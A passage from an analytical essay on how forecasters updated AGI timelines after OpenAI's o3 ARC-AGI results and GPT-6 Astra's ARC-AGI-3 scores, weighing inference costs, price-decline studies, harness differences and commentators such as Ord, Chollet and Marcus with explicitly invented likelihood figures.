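In April 2025 Ord became more critical. At the o1-pro price, o3 was barely above the trend set by o1, and the practice puzzles could easily explain the difference. He said he was now less impressed by the step from o1 to o3 and more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that broke the trend with a thousandth of the compute. His argument from price is now much weaker, because at ARC Prize's December 2025 price the six-attempt run costs $26, close to the original figure.

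Ord's best-known calculation, from the same thread, is that o3 wrote some 43 million words for each puzzle, nearly as many as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 137 pages per attempt. Ord's ten-year-old could solve such a puzzle in about four minutes. Ord granted that the model had achieved something, but said that this is "not how intelligence solves the puzzle".

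The calculation agrees with ARC Prize's token count, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token, and it doesn't depend on anyone's price list. However, it describes only the larger run. With six attempts, o3 wrote about 250,000 words per puzzle and scored 75.7%. That is still far more words than a child would need, but anyone who dismisses the result because of the 43 million words needs to explain why o3 did nearly as well with less than a hundredth as many. Ord didn't give a date for AGI or say that his own forecast had changed.

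### Readers who changed their timelines

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people often discuss risks from AI, one reader called the ARC-AGI score "a huge update". This reader had found Chollet's earlier doubts about LLMs convincing, mainly because no model had beaten his benchmark. The reader half expected Chollet to complain in his report that o3 had gone against the spirit of the test, but Chollet called it a breakthrough. The reader was therefore moved by both the score and a well-known sceptic's response to it.

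The reader had previously given significant probability both to AGI very soon and to AGI not being possible this century. After o3, AGI being 100 years off seemed much less plausible to them, though they still thought it was many years away. Their stated change was therefore at the far end of the distribution, but such a change can also raise the probability of AGI by 2030. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone gives 10% to AGI by 2030, 40% to AGI between 2031 and 2045, and 50% to anything later or never. If they think the o3 result had a probability of 0.3 in each of the first two cases and 0.1 in the last, their forecast becomes 15%, 60% and 25%. The probability of AGI by 2030 rises five points even though the result doesn't favour it over AGI in 2040.

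Another forum user answered that their timelines remained in the 2030s, because o3 had not dealt with long projects or lasting memory and might not work on tasks without easily checked answers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* moved its estimate of AGI's arrival perhaps a year earlier. It differed from Ord on costs, estimating that running costs fall about tenfold a year, which would close his thousandfold gap in three years.

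Some readers were responding to more than the ARC-AGI score. *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* notes that o3 ranked 175th among human competitors on the programming site Codeforces and solved 72% of the software problems in the benchmark SWE-Bench, where the best score had been 55% at the start of that month and 4.4% a year earlier. The essay also quotes an OpenAI researcher's admission that o3 was the most expensive model ever to run, so its optimism wasn't due to ignorance of the cost. Someone who updated on all of this had evidence that someone who considered only the ARC-AGI score did not, including a Codeforces rank that practice on 300 coloured-grid puzzles doesn't explain.

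### Would a weak generalizer fail however often it tried?

A later exchange on the same forum got closer to the real disagreement. The post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* claims that LLMs have made no progress on six basic problems, including generalization, the ability to apply learning to unfamiliar cases. A reader objected that o3 had plainly made some progress.

The post's author had also been excited by o3 until they learned from Ord's thread about the 1,024 attempts and the 43 million words. They also doubted Chollet's view that AI had gone from no ability to generalize to some. AI systems had generalized a little since at least 2012, when an image classifier could recognize a dog in a party hat, so if o3 also generalized only a little, not much had changed.

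The reader accepted that earlier models could generalize weakly, but argued that this made o3 more surprising, because a system with extremely weak generalization shouldn't be able to solve these puzzles even with unlimited attempts. Nobody told o3 when it had found the right answer, so it had to use its own attempts to settle on one. The reader thought GPT-3 would not have reached the right answer even with a trillion attempts. The reader also considered heavy computation while answering a weaker objection to a model than a need for masses of training data. It's fair to suspect memorization when a model needs that much data, but we don't really know how much computation a human brain does on the same puzzle.

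The author was unmoved and compared o3 to someone who climbs a tree and gets closer to the Moon than a friend on the ground, but no closer to reaching it.

How much extra attempts help depends on how a system chooses among them. If it takes the most common answer, as o3 apparently did, they help only when the model already produces the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. This supports the reader's claim, because the extra attempts amplify an ability the model must already have. But a system that can check its attempts needs far less ability. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results* describes how the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got 43% out of GPT-4o by having it write 2,048 programs per puzzle and testing each against the puzzle's worked examples. According to the same post, brute force with no AI at all can solve at least half of ARC-AGI. A fairly weak generalizer can therefore reach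 about 50% with enough attempts, so the reader's claim is too strong for scores up to that level.

Beyond that, brute force is hopeless, since ARC Prize estimates that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. o3 passed 75% with six attempts. The author's complaint about the number of attempts therefore mostly concerns the last 12 points, and the reader has the stronger argument about what o3 could do. The author's comparison with the tree still holds, because no score on ARC-AGI-1 could settle whether gains of this kind lead to AGI at all.

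### The likelihoods behind the readings

None of these people published likelihoods, so the figures below are invented to match the direction and rough strength of what each person argued. Everyone starts at a 30% probability of AGI by 2030, so that only the likelihoods differ.

| Reading | Probability of the result if AGI comes by 2030 | If later or never | 30% becomes | Background assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
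| Forum reader in the exchange | 0.30 | 0.10 | 56% | A weak generalizer fails however often it tries |
| Chollet | 0.30 | 0.15 | 46% | Memorized skills can't solve these puzzles |
| Ord | 0.22 | 0.20 | 32% | Money can buy an early look at ordinary progress |
| Marcus | 0.25 | 0.25 | 30% | Practice could explain the score |
| Author of the forum post | 0.20 | 0.20 | 30% | Small gains in generalization don't lead to AGI |
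| Wolf, with the premise he left out | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18% | A system close to AGI wouldn't need practice |

Nobody in the table stated a change in their timeline in the remarks reconstructed here. The forum reader who called the score a huge update did, and so did the essay that moved its AGI forecast perhaps a year earlier.

Only the last row shows a decrease. The other sceptics gave reasons to ignore the result or give it little weight. On this reconstruction, most of the disagreement over o3 was between people who updated towards short timelines and people who hardly updated. Some observers may well have updated away from short timelines, but the best-known critics didn't say they had.

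### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, but had told ARC Prize that it was not the December model, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences. The released model could process images, had less compute for each answer, and had been tuned further for chat and other products. OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC-AGI puzzles, though the model had probably been exposed to some indirectly because they are public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, it was also smaller.

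The released version of o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format that ARC Prize had introduced in March, it scored 1.9% and 2.9%. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left the figure off its leaderboard because the puzzles it answered first tended to be easier.

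Marcus, in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, took this as further reason to distrust the original announcement, and noted that the MIT laboratory's 61% from November might be better than the released model's score. He was right that customers couldn't get what the livestream had shown. But a lower score from a different model with less compute doesn't show that the December score was wrong, and ARC Prize had measured that score itself. Ord viewed the release more favorably, because o1 had scored about 31% and the released o3 therefore kept roughly half of the preview's improvement at a much lower cost.

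These results cast some doubt on the assumption about practice. If training on the puzzles had produced the whole jump from o1 to o3-preview, a model without that training should have scored about 31%, but it scored 53%. It is impossible to tell how much of the remaining drop was due to the missing practice, because OpenAI had also changed the model's size, compute and tuning. The experiment Marcus had asked for, which would have compared the same model with and without training on the puzzles, would have separated the effect of practice from those other changes.

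ARC-AGI-2 provides evidence about whether success at ARC-AGI-1 reflected a general ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Chollet guessed in December that o3 might score under 30% on the new benchmark even with high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. The released model scored under 3%, which fits his guess but doesn't properly test it, since he was talking about the preview. According to The Decoder, people without special training averaged 60%, but Chollet's 95% figure was for a smart person.

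A very low score on harder puzzles of the same kind should still have worried anyone who took the December result as proof of broad ability. In the earlier benchmark example, an observer who starts at 30%, sees a high score and then learns that the benchmark doesn't measure general ability should end at 18%. If high scores on such benchmarks were equally common in both worlds, the observer would return to 30%.

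The low scores were consistent with what Chollet had said, since he had claimed only that o3 had some ability to adapt and had predicted that a harder test would expose its limits. They also did not contradict the forum reader's argument, which concerned what a model needs in order to pass ARC-AGI-1. They counted most against the stronger assumption that a system able to adapt to one set of unfamiliar puzzles would soon cope with the next. But this evidence applied only to the models of spring 2025, and newer ones had largely solved ARC-AGI-2 by 2026.

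## Whether heavy use of compute counts for or against short timelines

ARC Prize's latest estimate is that o3's larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do the same work for about $5. Much of the disagreement about that cost was over how it would change. Observer A from the earlier example could argue that the first success at anything is expensive and the price then falls, so the capability o3 showed would soon be cheap. Observer B could argue that each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company already paying thousands of dollars to solve a puzzle a child can solve must be close to the limit of its method.

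### Turning a price trend into a likelihood

If the price of a fixed result falls by the same factor every year, the wait until it reaches a target is:

**years = log(price now / target price) / log(yearly factor)**

For o3's larger run, the table gives the wait from December 2024 at three rates. It also gives invented likelihoods for a costly win of that kind.

| Yearly fall in price | Wait for $4,560 to become $5 | Date | Probability of a costly win if AGI comes by 2030 | If later or never | 30% becomes |
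|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 4.2 years | March 2029 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 18% |
| 10 times | 3.0 years | December 2027 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 39% |
| 50 times | 1.7 years | September 2026 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 56% |

If prices fall 50-fold a year, an ability that costs thousands of dollars today will be cheap in two years, so we should see many expensive first successes if AGI is coming by 2030. If prices fall only 5-fold a year, solving even these puzzles with AI will cost more than paying a person until 2029. AGI by 2030 would then probably need a method that was cheap from the start, so expensive wins would be rare on the way there. The probability of an expensive win under "long" stays at 0.10 in both cases because buying a win doesn't depend on how prices change afterwards.

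The row for a fivefold fall has B's original likelihoods, and the row for a fiftyfold fall has A's. The two could agree about everything else in AI and still end up at 18% and 56%. Someone unsure of the rate has to average over the rows. If only the slowest and fastest rates were possible, an observer who gave the fastest a 20% chance would not change their timelines after the win, and anyone who gave it a higher chance would move towards short timelines.

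AGI requires much harder work than solving o3's puzzles. Suppose each step towards AGI multiplies the necessary compute by ten. By the end of 2030, $5 a task would cover one such step if prices fell fivefold a year, three if they fell tenfold and seven if they fell fiftyfold. Even at Ord's estimate of a fourfold yearly fall, o3's puzzles would reach $5 each in late 2029. A and B can therefore agree that o3's puzzles will be cheap by 2030 and still disagree about whether prices will fall faster than compute requirements grow.

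### A prediction made in advance

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of o3 said beforehand what would count against the optimistic view. The comment was about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which o3 had scored 25%, but the reasoning applies equally to puzzles. The commenter expected the price of the new ability to drop by orders of magnitude within months. They thought OpenAI had probably used an unoptimized model because an early headline would attract more investment than waiting half a year would save. They wrote that it would "make me do a massive update against the 'inference-time compute' paradigm" if a model of a given size simply needed a certain number of tries per problem, so that nobody could make the method much cheaper.

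Someone who accepts this test must also become more confident if the price does fall, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose the commenter gave the method a 50% chance of leading somewhere, was 90% sure of a large price fall, and would have dropped to 10% without one. Seeing the fall could then raise their confidence only to about 54%, because they had mostly counted on it already. A sceptic who also started at 50%, but gave the fall a 20% chance and would have dropped only to 40% without it, would have to rise to 90% after the same fall.

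### What later models charged for the same score

Six months after the announcement, no model on general sale had matched the preview's 75.7%. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* listed the released o3, on its high setting, at 60.8% for $0.50 per puzzle, and the smaller o4-mini at 58.7% for $0.41. The released o3 was about 50 times cheaper than the preview, which ARC Prize's latest figure puts at $26 per puzzle, but scored about 15 points lower.

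By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had caught up with the preview, scoring about 75% at $0.67 per puzzle, according to figures Ghauri (2025) took from ARC Prize's leaderboard for *Imagine if the price of oil dropped 300-fold in a single year*. His 300-fold fall in price depends on the preview's old price of $200 per puzzle, and using $26 instead gives a 39-fold fall.

The cost still fell very fast, at a rate of about 50 times a year over eleven months. At 10 times a year, the same score would have cost about $3 by then, and at 5 times a year nearly $6, still slightly more than a person costs. On this comparison, A's assumption did much better than B's.

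However, the 39-fold fall compares two models at two dates, and one of them, the preview, never had a price. The $26 figure is based on the price of o3-pro, which in June 2025 cost eight times as much per puzzle as the released o3 and scored slightly lower, so it is a doubtful guide to what the preview cost to run. If the preview cost no more per token than the released o3, the real fall was well below 39-fold. The comparison also covers only the run with six attempts. The $4,560 run scored 12 points higher, and the price of those extra points may have fallen faster or slower.

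### Falling prices and rising bills

Studies of other benchmarks cover many more models but measure different prices. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch warned that they might not last.

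A price per token can mislead when newer models write far more tokens for each answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used. Among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The fall was slower by almost half when every model was included. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, the cost fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

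The same study found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending. B is therefore partly right that the field sets records by spending more on compute.

The cost of the newest AI ability can rise while the cost of an older one falls. Suppose the cost of setting a new record rises by a factor of 5 each year, and the cost of matching any existing record falls by a factor of 10. An ability first reached three years from now would cost 125 times as much as today's record, and would take another 2.1 years to fall to today's price. Affordable AI would keep improving, but at only about 60% of the speed of the most expensive AI. A forecaster would miss this delay by looking only at falling prices, or miss the later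 price drops by looking only at the newest models.

In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 13 a year. The estimate follows the cheapest way of reaching each score and counts all the tokens a model uses. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware about Epoch's report, gives the example of answering a GPQA Diamond question at a fixed level of accuracy. The cost fell from $0.30 in January 2025 to $0.0004 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, less than 18 months later.

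The decline in cost slows over time, which the average doesn't show. Across five benchmarks, the cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached it, but only 32% a quarter (less than 5-fold a year) two years later. A's rate fits a new capability and B's fits an old one, though the slowdown was clear in only three of the benchmarks. If the decline slowed evenly over two years and then held steady, the cost of a $4,560 task would reach $5 after about 2.6 years, in the summer of 2027.

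*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a much slower price decline, using 21,024 list prices matched to a measure of capability built from many benchmarks. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, or by a factor of 1.7. The range of plausible values is wide, and the price index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. The estimate covers the whole market, including models that buyers seeking the lowest price would not choose, but even the price per token of the cheapest sufficiently capable models fell by a factor of only about 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

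Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but withdrew an earlier result because the data could not show whether the price had risen or fallen. All the token counts came from one measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The data included only 14 of the 87 models used in Epoch's estimate of the cheapest route, so they can't confirm or refute that estimate.

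| Study | Price followed | Period | Yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Per token, at a fixed score | Three years to 2025 | Fell 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | Fell 5 to 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Whole benchmark, most capable models | April 2024 to November 2025 | Rose 3 to 18 times |
| Epoch AI | Cheapest route to a fixed score, counting all tokens | 2023 to 2026 | Fell 13 times |
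| Zhu | Per token, at constant capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | Fell 1.7 times |
| Zhu | Per completed task | April 2025 to July 2026 | Unclear |

List prices also reflect commercial decisions. Willison (2026) noted that Luna's input price, previously the same as that of Anthropic's cheapest model, had dropped to a fifth of it. OpenAI said its latest software improvements had cut serving costs by 20%. Unless it had made other large savings, part of the price cut came out of its margin, which a company can't keep cutting every year.

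### Ord and Epoch on the cost of longer answers

Ord's argument that recent training methods work mainly through longer outputs also implies longer timelines. These methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A company can spread the cost of training over all its users, but every long answer adds a further cost.

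Ord drew on two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%. In the other, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the gain on the scale Ord used. Matching the first gain through training alone would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that growth in compute would produce less progress than people had expected, and that timelines should therefore be longer.

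Epoch AI thought this estimate was too uncertain to conclude much from. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes, and the slopes were based on a handful of points. A better training algorithm can also make the slope much steeper. In one comparison, at far smaller scales than o1's, a newer algorithm had more than twice the slope of an older one.

Epoch's main reply was that the high costs fall quickly. Companies can train small models to imitate large ones and teach models to reason more briefly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. An index of token prices would have risen even though the same work got cheaper, which may explain part of the gap between Zhu's estimate and Epoch's. A threefold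 fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the bottom of the 5-to-10-fold range that Epoch gave in February 2026.

Epoch accepted much of Ord's account, including that harder tasks often require more steps and that the first buyers may have to pay a great deal. But in its example, an AI that can first replicate the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000 might do so for $500 two years later, if costs keep falling at the fastest rate. This is a good answer to the claim that high costs are permanent, but a weaker one to Ord's claim about progress. If the next gain needs 100 times as much compute, a company must still obtain that compute before it can make the gain. AI could match people before it is affordable, so later price cuts don't change the date when a company first builds it, except by making AI cheaper to use in research along the way.

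How serious this is depends on what the extra compute is used for. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on a larger one. A person also charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. In a companion analysis, Redwood Research used tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take people. On tasks that they completed half the time, leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, though someone still has to find out which attempts failed. If B is right that the method is reaching its limit, that percentage should have risen as the tasks got longer, but on these tasks it did not.

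A was right that an expensive success would soon be cheap, although a 50-fold annual fall in price seems to last only for a while. B was right that new records would keep getting more expensive, but wrong to treat the price of a first success as a sign that the method was nearly exhausted. If both accept that prices fall about 10-fold a year in the long run, and neither thinks that rate more probable in one world than the other, the invented likelihoods would put both at 39%, down from 56% for A and up from 18% for B.

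### Why a cheap score is not general ability

That agreement depends on the table's assumption that success on the puzzles is a step towards AGI. A falling price does little to support that assumption. For example, chess programs stronger than Deep Blue now run on a phone, but they can still only play chess.

Prices can also fall because companies get better at the particular test. Once a large model can solve a type of problem, a company can train a small one on its solutions. Epoch acknowledges that such models tend to be more brittle and to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. When Zhu checked nine of the benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, six behaved differently for models released in different years, as one would expect if some models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models, but it slowed the estimated fall in price, by more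 than half under two of three statistical methods.

A real saving on one kind of task may not extend to another. The released o3 scored only 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2, even at its high setting, and in June 2025 ARC Prize took every laboratory's poor results on those puzzles as a sign that their systems shared the same limitations. Later models overcame that weakness, but the gap between tests and ordinary work remained. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. The six models included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's benchmark index.

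## GPT-6 Astra and successes credited to rival theories

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Critics and admirers of o3 had mostly agreed on its score, but people disagreed about Astra's because ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two, 62.7% and 99.9%. They also drew conclusions about different questions. OpenAI's president suggested that AGI might have arrived, while Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "vindicating" for a theory of how AI ought to work. Either kind of disagreement can look like opposite updating about timelines, even if everyone's forecast moves the same way.

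### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, a model was given a puzzle and had to produce the answer. ARC-AGI-3 puts it in an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The model has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. People can solve all of the games.

According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize scores each level by dividing the human number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level. Only actions that change the game count, so thinking longer doesn't lower the score.

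Astra could therefore have scored 62.7% even if it solved every level, by taking about 26% more actions than a person. But ARC Prize finds that leading models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game, so Astra probably lost most of its points on levels it never worked out.

ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. On each turn, the model gets the information it needs to play and any notes it has kept, but not the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between requests. When the conversation gets too long, this harness also uses "compaction", which condenses the earlier part so the model can keep using it.

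ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort. The table gives four of them, with the cost of each whole run to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,100 | 98.6% for $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,700 | 99.9% for $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,200 | 98.0% for $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,800 | 96.7% for $23,500 |

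Astra's score depended more on what it could remember than on how hard it reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that with reasoning switched off in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result in the Standard harness. When Astra solved the same game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens, presumably because the model didn't have to work everything out again.

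These figures fit poorly with Observer B's argument about o3, that a company without a better method can buy a good score, because the higher score cost less. Astra was still expensive compared with a person. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 135 games, and the test set contains only some of them, so the 99.9% run cost at least $139 per game. ARC Prize had paid people about $18 for each game they completed.

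The most striking result is how quickly Astra learned. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and the baseline is the median number of actions among those who completed a level, so the comparison is with a typical player. In March, The Decoder had described a stricter baseline, the second-best of ten first-time players. The 96% doesn't apply to the run that scored 62.7%, although people often quote the two together.

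### Which score counts as the result

A table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, listed Astra at 99.9%, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. A footnote disclosed that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, while the older models had been scored on the Standard harness.

ARC Prize had tested those two without the memory features Astra had. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning this difference.

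In the like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. That is still a very large gain on a test where no leading model had reached 1% in March. According to intenex, a commenter on Hacker News, the launch scorecard included an estimate that Sol would score roughly 30% with OpenAI's harness. If so, Astra's gain over Sol is about 55 points in the like-for-like comparison and about 70 when both use OpenAI's harness, so the choice of harness hardly affects which way a forecast should move.

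People can still reasonably disagree about which score matters more. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter tests what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the adapter is also closer to how people play, because a person remembers what they have just tried.

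A traditional objection to harnesses is that the person who writes one may do part of the thinking. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard for that reason. But a general memory feature can't contain the solution to a game its designers have never seen. OpenAI says its settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, and TNW reports that any developer can use them. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, but rivals can build their own harnesses, and Opus 5 cleared every level with one that Nvidia built.

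The Duke objection therefore does little to weaken the 99.9% result. Nvidia's result weakens it more, because it suggests that some of the gap between 30.2% and 99.9% came from software that an older model could also have used. For forecasting AGI, which would presumably have a memory, the 99.9% score better reflects what AI systems can now do, though the Standard scores better reflect how fast the models themselves are improving.

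People who agree on everything else can update in opposite directions if one of them is mistaken about the comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that two readers start at 30% for AGI by 2030. The first sees the headline and wrongly believes that scores on an unchanged test rose from 7.8% to 99.9%. This reader gives that evidence a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the forecast to 63%. The next day both read an accurate account and agree that the ratio should be 2.5. The first reader corrects the error and drops from 63% to 52%, while the second, who missed the headline, rises from 30% to 52%. Both forecasts are now 22 points higher than before the release.

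### What people had said beforehand

ARC Prize's refusal to call Astra AGI was consistent with its statement at the benchmark's launch that a score close to the maximum would not prove that AGI had arrived. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize points out that the real world is more complex and open-ended.

ARC Prize wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. It now thinks this is true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models. Anyone who considered slow learning a main obstacle to AGI has a reason to move towards short timelines, and a stronger one if they said so in advance.

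When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He also predicted that a leading model would saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on how much companies targeted it. In remarks quoted in a Hacker News discussion that intenex started, he noted that it had taken six months, so progress had been about twice as fast as he expected. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he has brought forward his forecast for AGI but gives no new date.

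That is more than he or the best-known critics offered after o3, when hardly anyone said which way their timeline had moved. It is less clear how far Chollet's timeline should have moved. His prediction came true early only if the Provider Adapter score counts, because 62.7% is not saturation. He had also allowed for companies targeting the benchmark, and OpenAI's assurance about its harness settings does not cover how it trained the model. If OpenAI did train for games of this kind, the speed is less surprising. Even if it didn't, someone who predicts "about a year" should usually give six months a reasonable chance, and saturating a benchmark in half the expected time doesn't halve the time left until AGI.

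### Has AGI arrived, or is it nearer?

At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back in a few years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model". According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. OpenAI made no formal claim to have reached AGI in its launch materials. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) reads Brockman's remark as a claim about history, like saying the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of what phones do today.

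ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change", but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Brockman and Knoop might expect the same abilities from AI in 2028 and still disagree about Astra, because they may define AGI differently. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize defines it as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person.

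The games are more relevant to ARC Prize's definition than to OpenAI's. OpenAI's is better judged by how Astra does at ordinary jobs, for which there is less evidence. The news site EconoTimes noted on 28 October 2026 that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a benchmark of workplace tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version, covering 44 occupations, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked significantly lower on it than Sol had.

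People who believe AGI is already here have no forecast of its arrival to update. According to Semafor, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said by March that AGI was here, at a time when the best model scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra may have made him more confident of that.

Before Astra came out, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus had argued against claims like Huang's in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature* rather than to Huang. They accept that a general intelligence would presumably do well on benchmarks, but argue that systems without general intelligence can too, especially when companies train on the tests or on similar material. If so, a high score is probable whether or not AGI has arrived, which makes it weak evidence for AGI.

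As with o3, a reader could agree with all of that and still update strongly towards short timelines, if models on course for AGI by 2030 would be much more likely to have mastered unfamiliar games by now than models that are not.

| Person or organisation | Position after the release or before it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | People may one day date AGI to about now | Has AGI arrived? |
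| Huang, in March | AGI is already here | Has AGI arrived? |
| ARC Prize | A major advance, but no claim of AGI | Has AGI arrived? |
| Marcus | Impressive, and good news for symbolic methods | Which methods work? |
| Chollet | Progress is faster than expected, so AGI is nearer | When will AGI arrive? |

Only Chollet describes a change in a timeline, so placing Brockman and Marcus on opposite sides of a dispute about dates would be a guess.

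### Marcus and the symbols in Astra's notes

Marcus published his first response on the day of the release and labelled it very tentative. He found Astra "pretty impressive" and thought it might be a genuine advance. He also suspected it would have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks, and wanted to see whether it could manage any of the ten tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He gave no date for AGI.

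Astra's note-taking pleased him. To keep track of a game, it invented a compact notation for objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. One short line recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a separate harness where it could run code. For the maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

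Marcus has long favoured a neurosymbolic approach to AI, and as part of it he wants systems to build explicit models of the world out of symbols. Belle and Marcus reject the idea that "scaling is all you need" in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. Marcus found it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build and use symbolic models, though he added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was.

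Marcus had made a similar argument in July 2025, after the releases of o3 and xAI's Grok 4. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* presents the field's history as one in which influential researchers tried to suppress a good idea and ended up confirming it. In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader summed up his case as saying that language models do better when they can run Python, a symbolic programming language. "Looks like a surrender to me," the reader wrote, adding that by this standard the big AI companies had been winning since 2022. Another reader replied that Marcus's complaint was that the field's leaders had denied the need for such tools.

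The charge of surrender assumes that Marcus wanted to replace neural networks, but in 2018 he wrote that there was no need to abandon deep learning, which he considered one tool among many. More recently, when someone asked why he treated the laboratories' use of harnesses and neurosymbolic tools as a failure, he replied that he didn't. A language model that calls a program to do arithmetic is at least compatible with what he has long recommended.

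The critics have a better argument about how much credit his theory deserves. The theory could mean that a capable AI must use symbols somewhere, or that engineers must build symbolic components into it. Astra's notes support the first claim but not the second, because ARC Prize describes a notation that the model made up as it played, and OpenAI has revealed little about how the system works. If the model learned to write useful symbols without anyone designing them in, that would also be a success for general learning methods.

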